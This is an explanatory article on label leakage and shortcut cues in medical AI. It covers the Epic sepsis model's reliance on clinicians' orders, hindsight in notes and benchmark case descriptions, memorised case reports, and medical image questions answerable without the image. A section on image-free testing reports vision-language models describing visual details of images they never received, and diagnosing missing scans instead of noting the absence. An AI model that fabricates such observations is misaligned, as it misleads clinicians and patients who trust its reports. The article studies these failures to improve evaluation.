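This assumes that the researchers counted scores until discharge for patients without sepsis. Their description is unclear on this for the last analysis, but the percentages in the table suggest that they did. Those percentages imply that the model flagged roughly a fifth of the patients without sepsis in all three analyses. That share would probably have fallen if scores for these patients had stopped at their first order.

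The 0.47 is therefore not good evidence that the model ranked patients worse than chance, and part of the large fall from 0.87 may be due to the method. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is less affected, because the typical order for a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics came less than an hour before the criteria were met. The simple model was also tested over the same periods, so stay length does not easily explain why the Epic model's performance fell more.

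The same method can favour the model in another setting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a revised version of the Epic model on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. They included emergency patients who soon went home, so the median stay for patients without sepsis was only 4.7 hours. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset. The AUROC was 0.86.

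Tuttle and colleagues then ran a test closer to what staff face during a shift. At each hour after admission, they checked how well a patient's highest score from the previous two hours predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated a common practice in which staff silence a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. The hourly task is harder because it requires predicting when sepsis will begin as well as who will get it, so the fall from 0.86 doesn't measure the bias alone.

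### Whether the alerts help patients

After Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other studies of the same model in clinical use had found that it reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44 percent and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner.

Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, that matches the claim about antibiotics. The model ran for 598 emergency patients in 2019, but staff saw the alerts for only 285 of them, chosen at random. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The lead investigator, Yasir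 Tarabichi, argued that the 2021 Michigan test measured how well the model performs, not whether doctors do better with it.

An alert can help even if it follows a doctor's suspicion. In the Michigan data, the first sign of suspicion was a lactate test in 47 percent of cases and antibiotics in 24 percent. An alert that arrives between the test and the antibiotics may still speed up treatment by reminding a busy doctor to act on a result or by informing a colleague about the patient. At MetroHealth, pharmacists also saw the alerts and reported feeling more connected to the doctors' decisions.

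The MetroHealth result is therefore compatible with an AUROC near 0.5 before any order. The two studies measure different things, and a hospital that wants faster treatment should give more weight to the randomised one. But that study was small and took place in one emergency department, so other hospitals may not see the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

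The evidence on deaths is weaker. The 44 percent comes from a study by Cull and colleagues that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who pay more attention to sepsis may record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 of the patients die. If it then also records 50 mild cases in which nobody dies, the odds of death fall by 38 percent, from 20/80 to 20/130, even though the number of deaths is the same.

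A newer before-and-after study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 hospital encounters, 14,254 of them after clinicians could see the model's scores. In this later period, 1.21 percent of patients died, compared with 1.82 percent predicted by a model trained on the earlier period. Antibiotic use was 43.5 percent, compared with a predicted 47.0 percent.

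The difference in deaths may be too large to be caused by the alerts alone. It equals a third of all expected deaths, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. If the study's hospitals were typical, the alerts would have had to prevent almost every death involving sepsis. Other changes in patients or care between the two periods probably caused some of the difference.

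### The revised, locally trained version

Epic released the revised version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. It learns from a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Its inputs still include the drugs that patients receive.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own data. They repeated the analysis with only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

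| Health system | Median stay without sepsis | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.7 days | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.0 days | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drop is small at every site, including the hospital where the original model had fallen to 0.47, which is evidence of a real improvement. The revised model also did better than the original on the same patients at every site, both before the criteria and before the first order.

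The new model does not account for all of the difference between 0.47 and 0.80. In Wong and colleagues' study, even the original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 in Kamran and colleagues' data. Wong and colleagues included emergency patients who were never admitted, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The two health systems with the shortest stays also had the highest AUROCs, as expected if short stays gave patients without sepsis fewer chances of a high score. Wong and colleagues suggest another reason, that the model is better at finding sepsis that begins outside the hospital. An earlier study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the original version did worse where more patients had cancer or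 several illnesses.

Measured performance depends a lot on which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

The label also depends on doctors' orders, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats is therefore counted as not having it, and a model's alert for that patient is scored as a false alarm. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff could also see the alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could have made the patient count as a sepsis case. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, which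 is somewhat reassuring, but the original version had already been sending alerts.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this effect by running the model silently. For Sepsis-3, performance did not drop when they used only scores from before cultures and intravenous antibiotics. But they had already set the start of sepsis at the earliest culture or antibiotic, so this restriction could remove few scores, and their 0.89 was in effect already based on scores from before those orders.

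When they used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.75, but they report in their discussion no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. The fall may reflect a change in the patients included, since another measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common in the test group, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This could happen if the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test, who are sicker and harder to tell apart. The result therefore doesn't show how much the revised model relies on the lactate test order.

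Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before their blood count results were available, and the model's scores are too unreliable at that stage. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised version, and more than 100 still used the original.

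## Clinical notes that state or imply the answer

Doctors write down in their notes the suspicions that their orders only imply. A discharge summary usually names the final diagnosis but, like the codes derived from it, isn't available until the patient leaves. Notes from earlier in the stay are harder to judge. A progress note may include a comment that the patient will probably go home tomorrow, and a drug listed in the history can reveal a disease that nobody names. For instance, a patient who takes levodopa probably has Parkinson's disease.

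Doctors also fill in templates and copy passages from one note to the next. If a doctor starts an admission note on Monday and finishes it on Tuesday after seeing a scan, the record may still date the whole note to Monday.

### Which phrases are fair at admission

Suppose a model must name the cause of an invented patient's illness at admission, and researchers give it this text from the discharge summary:

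> A 67-year-old man on apixaban for atrial fibrillation came in after two days of black stools. Haemoglobin was 7.1 on arrival. Endoscopy showed a bleeding duodenal ulcer, which we clipped. On further questioning he reported taking ibuprofen every day. We started treatment for *H. pylori*. He will probably go home tomorrow.

| Phrase | Fair at admission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban for atrial fibrillation | Yes | The patient had the condition and the drug before he arrived |
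| Two days of black stools | Yes, if he reported them on arrival | This is why he came |
| Haemoglobin 7.1 | Only once staff can read the result | The laboratory needs time after the blood is drawn |
| Bleeding duodenal ulcer | No | It is the answer |
| Daily ibuprofen | Doubtful | He was already taking it, but the doctor may have asked again only because of the ulcer |
| Treatment for *H. pylori* | No | Doctors treat this bacterium because it causes ulcers |

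Deleting the words "bleeding duodenal ulcer" would leave the endoscopy, the clip and the *H. pylori* treatment, which together point to the same diagnosis. Even the fair phrases reflect some hindsight, because a doctor who knows about the ulcer will mention the black stools and may leave out the patient's complaint of a sore knee. The last sentence reveals little about the diagnosis, but it would almost give away the answer to a model that predicts when patients go home.

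### Discharge plans in earlier notes

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,956 patients who underwent planned spine surgery, 438 of whom went home the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to medical text, to identify those 438 patients from notes written before the discharge decision.

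They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to find the words the model relied on most. These included "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about going home soon. If a word ranked among the most influential and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, the team replaced it with a mask in the training notes. "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", for example, lost the word "tomorrow". They then trained the same kind of model again:

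| | Original notes | Masked training notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It reflects both how well a model ranks patients and how closely its probabilities match the actual frequencies, which is called calibration. Because the ranking became slightly worse, the improvement probably came from better calibration. In a test group with 88 next-day discharges, the new model would find about 10 fewer of them and raise about 12 fewer false alarms.

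The AUROC of 0.85 does not show how well a model can do without the discharge terms, because the team masked them in the training notes but not the test notes. They also did not test the effect of masking random words, so some of the change may come from removing words in general.

Filtering by date could not have caught these cues. When a surgeon writes "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation, the note predates the discharge, so it passes any timestamp check. As with an antibiotic order, whether the phrase is a fair input depends on the purpose. It could help a manager count tomorrow's free beds, but not a surgeon deciding who is ready to leave. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate legitimate planning from leakage.

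The date filter may have introduced another cue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could still have notes from the first three days after it. Any of those later notes would reveal that the patient had stayed longer. A hospital could not apply this rule because it doesn't know the discharge date in advance. Elsewhere the paper describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid the problem.

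An earlier paper from the same team, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), reports the same results for the language model, so it is not independent evidence. It also describes an experiment that combined the notes with structured data such as laboratory results and procedures. Before masking, the best model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges and raised 17 false alarms. After masking, it predicted no next-day discharges. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.92 to 0.91), and its Brier score fell from 0.09 to 0.02.

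Cho and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more cautious. But the masked model predicted that every patient would stay and was right 96 percent of the time, so only about 4 percent of the patients in that test went home the next day, compared with 22 percent in the first test. Giving every patient the average probability would produce a Brier score of 0.17 at 22 percent and 0.04 at 4 percent, so the two tests' Brier scores are not comparable. The rarer outcome may also explain why no patient's probability reached the 0.5 threshold.

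### Case descriptions written from discharge summaries

Researchers increasingly test large language models by asking them to diagnose real patients. They often take the case description from a discharge summary or have another language model rewrite it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes the task.

They used emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and prepared several descriptions of each patient. One was a summary of the kind used in an existing benchmark, and another was the history section of the discharge summary. A third was a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival, made from the nurse's first assessment, the patient's earlier illnesses, allergies and family history. Four language models read each description and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The table gives their average accuracy on 1,053 patients:

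| Description | Accuracy | Accuracy after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction of arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The models scored 14 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 20 points higher with the discharge history. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score but left these gaps almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found the gaps in an exploratory analysis, then set a criterion for success before repeating the test on 1,091 other patients. The gaps were then 11 and 18 points.

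Some of the difference comes from information that a doctor could have had at the bedside. MIMIC-IV has no notes by emergency doctors from the time of arrival, so the reconstruction lacks the patient's own account of the illness beyond the main complaint. The models did no better with the reconstruction than with only the complaint and the patient's sex, which suggests that it omits much of what a doctor would learn by talking to the patient. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The gaps also depend on the prompt, and with different instructions one model's were 10 and 7 points.

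A filter for summaries that stated the diagnosis rejected 34.6 percent of the benchmark-style summaries, but 46.9 percent of those that passed still contained a diagnosis term. Symptoms and synonyms were also informative, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on the summaries. When they removed words about diagnoses, tests, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history together, the classifier still chose the right group for 49.9 percent of patients, compared with 35.8 percent from the main complaint alone.

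Language models have also inferred rare diseases from treatments mentioned in case descriptions, according to an audit by Yang and colleagues (2026) cited by Zhu and colleagues.

In some benchmarks, the model can order tests before it gives a diagnosis. If the real patient never had a test, a second model invents the result, often after reading the whole record, including the diagnosis. This leaked the answer less than Zhu and colleagues expected. Telling the second model the diagnosis made a classifier at most 1.4 points more accurate at recovering it from the invented laboratory results. The case description again mattered more. Six language models that could order real test results scored 7 points higher on average with the benchmark-style summary than with the reconstruction, although their ranking hardly changed. Such a benchmark may therefore be useful for comparing models but overstate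 how well each would do in an emergency department.

These tests used only fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own computers. Stronger models may need the hints less, or may be better at using them.

### Cues in the wording of test sentences

Zhu and colleagues compare these hints to the habits of people who write test questions for language software. The best-known medical example is MedNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The first sentence comes from a patient's notes, and doctors wrote a second that follows from it, contradicts it or might be true. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, showed that a classifier could predict the relationship better than chance from the second sentence alone. Doctors often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation or describing the patient as healthy. For a sentence that might be true, they tended to choose a condition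 that often accompanies the one in the notes. The test was meant to measure how well software compares the two sentences, but the classifier could learn these habits without comparing them.

### How benchmarks remove the answer

Several recent benchmarks try to remove the answer before the test. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses 188 difficult lung cases, each divided into three stages: the first presentation, the first test results and the later evidence. Before the first stage, a language model deletes any phrase in the presentation that directly states the confirmed diagnosis. In the invented note, this would remove the mention of the ulcer but could leave the *H. pylori* treatment. The people who built the case collection had also reviewed each stage for retrospective remarks and for evidence that was not yet available. The model being tested is given images only from the stages it has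 reached.

In *AgentEHR*, Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave language models access to the hospital database itself. They removed columns that reveal the outcome, including the times of discharge and death, where the patient went after discharge, the length of an intensive-care stay and whether the patient died in hospital. They also masked traces in the pharmacy data that indirectly reveal later events.

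Even with these steps, the model predicts diagnoses at the end of the hospital stay. MIMIC does not record when doctors made each diagnosis, so Liao and colleagues dated all of them to one minute before discharge and set the prediction time one minute before that. The model can therefore search records from almost the entire stay, including treatments given after the diagnosis. Its score measures how well it can work out the final list of diagnoses from a nearly complete record, rather than how well it can diagnose patients early.

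Replacing the diagnosis with a placeholder can itself help a classifier. *MMRareBench* (2026), a benchmark of rare diseases built from published reports, removes each report's title, abstract and conclusion, and in some tasks replaces the disease name with a fixed placeholder. An automated check then discards about 30 percent of the candidate questions, partly because the answer is still in the text. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder in the benchmark-style summaries, their classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1 to 52.5 percent, but it did not rise when they deleted the terms. The placeholder shows where an author named the diagnosis, and authors may do this more often for some diseases than for others. A language model that has not trained on the benchmark has less opportunity to learn such a pattern.

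### Reading a diagnosis and working one out

A diagnosis may also appear legitimately in the text at admission, for example in an X-ray report that mentions pneumonia. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits that led to admission, using only records dated before the admission. They had a language model check whether those records supported each diagnosis the hospital later billed. About a third had direct support, and 30 percent had none. The researchers excluded the unsupported diagnoses because scoring a model on them would penalise it for not knowing the future.

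Of the diagnoses with direct support, 43 percent were named in the model's input. Language models without special training found 37 to 65 percent of the named diagnoses but only 3 to 31 percent of the others. A single score would combine these two abilities, but a doctor who has just read the X-ray report needs help mainly with the diagnoses it does not mention. A small model trained on the benchmark's own data found 56 percent of the unnamed diagnoses. Some of the gain from training may reflect the hospital's billing habits, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient worked much worse than the trained model.

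Li and colleagues dated each test result to the time of the test. Staff could typically read a laboratory result 1.2 hours after the test and an X-ray report 1.8 hours after, so the model sometimes received results that the doctors did not yet have.

### Giving the model one fact at a time

A complete case description also spares the model the work of deciding what to ask. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could solve when it received all the information at once. The model then started with limited information and requested further facts one at a time. For comparison, it also read each complete case without the diagnosis, picked the most useful facts, and made a fresh diagnosis from those facts alone:

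| | After 3 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts requested one at a time | 33.1% | 52.5% |
| Facts picked after reading the whole case | 73.5% | 77.3% |

Some requests repeated an earlier question or found nothing, so three requests produced only about two new facts on average, which explains part of the difference. But when Ling gave the model the same number of facts from the hindsight selection, it still solved 63.0 percent of the cases. Letting the model choose from a menu of possible questions did not help, so it is unlikely that the problem was just badly phrased requests.

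A doctor who writes a summary after the diagnosis makes a similar selection, with the added advantage of knowing the answer. Ling's experiment shows that a description can make a case much easier without naming the disease or including anything false. Its cases came from existing benchmarks, including exam questions, so it does not measure how much easier such a selection makes cases in hospital notes.

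Cao and Chen also report a large fall in accuracy when models work through a case in stages, but their main comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the information. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.30 when it relied on its own intermediate answers and 0.88 when it received those of specialists. The specialists' answers included an updated list of possible diagnoses, which probably often contained the right one.

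### Labels that enter through prompt examples

Researchers can also leak labels through a language model's prompt. Prompts often include a few examples with the correct answers, and those examples may come from the records of patients who later appear in the test.

In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in their own study of 21 recorded consultations between surgeons and the families of 19 children. The task was to recognise when the speakers were sharing a decision, for example by discussing risks or asking about preferences. In each of 19 rounds, the researchers held out one child's consultations for testing and trained on those of the other 18.

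In one version, a language model rated every passage using four labelled examples from other children, and a second model then learned from these ratings. To save time, the team computed the ratings once and reused them in every round. If the prompt for child B contained a labelled example from child A, then in the round that held out A, the second model still trained on B's ratings, which A's label had influenced. This happened in 3 of the 19 rounds, even though no child's prompt contained that child's own labels.

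Modenesi and colleagues did not estimate how much this raised the scores, and they left the affected results out of their main comparison. The remedy is to reselect the examples and recompute the ratings in each round, using only the children in the training group.

### Memorised case reports

Many diagnosis benchmarks use published case reports, which a language model may have memorised during training. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), for instance, contains 14,489 cases from medical journals, and only a little over 16 percent date from after January 1, 2024.

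*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for memorisation in which models received the title and first sentence of a case report and had to produce the second. The researchers reviewed by hand the tenth of the answers closest to the original text and found no exact match. The models also could not reliably name the journals or authors. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model might still remember that an unusual set of symptoms led to a particular diagnosis.

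Another way to check for memorisation is to compare accuracy on older and newer cases. *DiagnosisArena* (2025) breaks down accuracy by year of publication and reports little sign of memorisation, apart from a slight drop in 2024 for one model, Baichuan-M1. This comparison can mislead if newer cases are harder or easier than older ones. Other researchers use only recent reports. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), for example, uses reports published from July 2024 onwards.

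A report can appear online or as a preprint before the publication date listed in a database. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looked for the earliest public version of 1,372 skin-disease reports listed under 2025 or later. It excluded 96 (7 percent) because the text or a related preprint had been public before 2025.

Recent cases reduce the risk of memorisation but do nothing about hindsight, since the authors of new reports also know the diagnosis when they write. The two explanations therefore predict different results:

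| Test | If the model remembers the case | If the description contains a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases published after its training ended | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
| Remove later information from a case it may have seen | Accuracy may stay high if the model still recognises the case | Accuracy falls |
| Train a new classifier on other patients | The classifier has no memory of the case to use | The classifier can learn the cue |

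Zhu and colleagues' results fit the last column. Their text classifier was 15 points more accurate with the benchmark-style summary than with the reconstruction of arrival, and 22 points more accurate with the discharge history. These gaps are about as large as the language models'. Memorised cases cannot explain the classifier's gaps, because it had learned only from other patients.

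## Medical image questions that can be answered without the image

Researchers often test vision-language models, which take both images and text, on sets of questions called benchmarks. A typical question comes with a scan and four or five possible answers. The score is meant to measure how well the model reads the scan, but, as with case descriptions, the model may be able to find the answer from the text alone.

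### How the words point to the answer

Here is an invented example:

> A 66-year-old smoker has been coughing up blood and has lost 8 kilograms. What does the chest X-ray show?
> (A) A broken collarbone
> (B) A mass with irregular edges in the upper right lung and enlarged lymph nodes
> (C) A curved spine
> (D) Air under the diaphragm

Someone who cannot see the X-ray would still choose B. The history suggests lung cancer, and none of the other options explains that history. B is also the longest and most detailed option, as right answers often are, because the question writer has to make them precise. When a question gives no history, a model can guess from how common each finding is. If a question asks which finding is absent, "collapsed lung" is a good guess, because most people who have a chest X-ray don't have a collapsed lung.

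Radiologists also use the patient's history, so it is fine for a model to use it in a hospital. The history is a shortcut cue here only because the score is meant to measure how well the model reads images.

Language models now write many of these questions. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o listed the findings in each radiology report and turned them into four-option questions, without seeing the images. More than a third of the questions test whether a tested model can recognise that something is absent. Radiologists checked samples for accuracy and for agreement with the X-ray, but the paper doesn't describe any check of whether a model could answer without the image.

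### Six benchmarks without their images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from three medical and three general benchmarks. They gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) without mentioning that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60 to 99 percent across benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

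The models often wrote as if they had seen an image, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. In a separate test of 200 questions with no images, the models tested described non-existent visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose a missing scan or skin photograph, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. A hospital doctor might therefore receive a convincing report on an image that had failed to upload.

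The prompts for the medical benchmarks encouraged the models to answer by naming the benchmark, referring to an image and, for multiple-choice questions, requiring exactly one choice. Naming the benchmark alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the team tested this. The model may have learned the style of those questions during training, or even the questions themselves.

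Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark covering 30 subjects, guessing lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in 5. They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. They infer this from one model's scores, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Still, a developer who screens questions by asking a model to guess could miss some that the model can answer without the image.

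### Subtracting lucky guesses

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images includes questions it would get right by luck. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with images and 45 percent without them on four-option questions. It keeps 45/60, or 75 percent, of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25 percent in either case, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to (45 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 57 percent.

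If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *n* options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. With four options, a model with 60 percent accuracy can answer 47 percent of the questions without guessing, and one with 45 percent accuracy can answer 27 percent, or 57 percent as many.

The same correction applied to Asadi and colleagues' figures for MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 difficult medical questions with five options, gives:

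| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept after subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues say that in every test, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images brought. The last row contradicts this, because images added 39.9 points to the 37.9 that Gemini 3 Pro scored without them. Their figures for the same model on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, also contradict it. On yes-or-no questions, we would learn little from the claim even if it were true, because random guessing scores 50 percent and leaves at most 50 points to gain.

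The correction assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer. A model that declines to answer can score below chance, in which case subtracting 25 or 20 points makes no sense.

Tests of later models show that the result also depends on how much a model uses the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions with and without images. On ReXVQA, average accuracy was 74 percent with images and 61 percent without, so the models kept 73 percent of their above-chance accuracy when the images were removed. On MedXpertQA-MM, average accuracy was 43 percent with images and 41 percent without.

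Images added only about 1 point after rounding in Ahmed and colleagues' test, but 17 to 40 points in Asadi and colleagues' test of the same benchmark. Asadi's team let the models reason at length, whereas Ahmed's team cut most replies off at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions asked without images, and the averages leave those out. A small drop in score after removing images can therefore mean that a model used them poorly, even if the questions require them.

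Outside medicine, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports results for 28 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 science questions. In total, the models gave 11,102 correct answers with the images and 6,570 without them, or 59 percent as many. These counts are not adjusted for guessing.

### A text-only model that outscored radiology residents

Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the X-rays. The version they used has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. On held-out questions, it scored higher than all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and on average more than 10 percent higher than the radiologists.

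Qwen2.5 is unlikely to have memorised the test questions, because it came out about nine months before ReXVQA and its training set did not include them. It must have learned regularities in how the questions were written and which answers were usually right, so it serves as a baseline for the benchmark that uses only these cues.

The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty, who had answered questions on 200 cases for Pal and colleagues. They scored 65.7, 69.7 and 77.3 percent. They had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so they had little chance to learn the patterns in them.

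Pal and colleagues had compared Google's MedGemma with the same residents and, because it scored 83.8 percent on those cases, argued that AI now exceeded expert performance in reading chest X-rays. The text-only model's result undermines this argument, because it shows that a model can outscore the residents on this benchmark without seeing an X-ray. It does not show that MedGemma ignored the images.

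### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make comparisons between models fairer. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and test all the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it answers correctly, but they skipped this step in their own test:

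| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place throughout, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. After cleaning, those two were only about 10 questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and 5 on MMMU-Pro, so their new order could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a clearer change.

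The number of questions B-Clean deletes is a poor measure of how many can be answered without the image. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of them, and B-Clean would delete those. It deleted 74 percent of MedXpertQA-MM. The share expected from guessing alone rises with the number of models. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61 percent of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70 percent expected from random guessing.

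The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its wrong answers with the image will score close to zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating these scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that were not used in the cleaning.

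### What the answer options reveal

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on image questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on those from *JAMA*. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text.

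The team then chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the image and 37.7 percent without it, so it kept 57 percent of its accuracy. Each question had five options, and subtracting the 20 percent expected from guessing from both scores lowers that share to 38 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without images because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is essential.

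To find out what GPT-5 was using, Gu and colleagues replaced wrong options with answers taken from unrelated questions:

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Accuracy rose when GPT-5 had the image, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out, but fell to chance without it, even though the right answer was still on the list. GPT-5 must have been getting information from the original wrong options. It may have remembered the published question, since the full set of options would identify it better than "What is the diagnosis?" does. It may also have picked the option that had most in common with the others, which is often a good guess because question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. The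 experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7 to 42.9 percent. This is about the increase one would expect if the model never chose "Unknown", because guessing among four options instead of five raises the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 25 percent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such cues in 7,706 questions from six medical sets. They also tested open models in 13 configurations with parts of each question missing:

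| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Removing the question text lowered the models' performance more than removing the image did. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate program on the answer options and the name of the question set. It scored 57.8 percent on one set, where guessing would score 20 percent.

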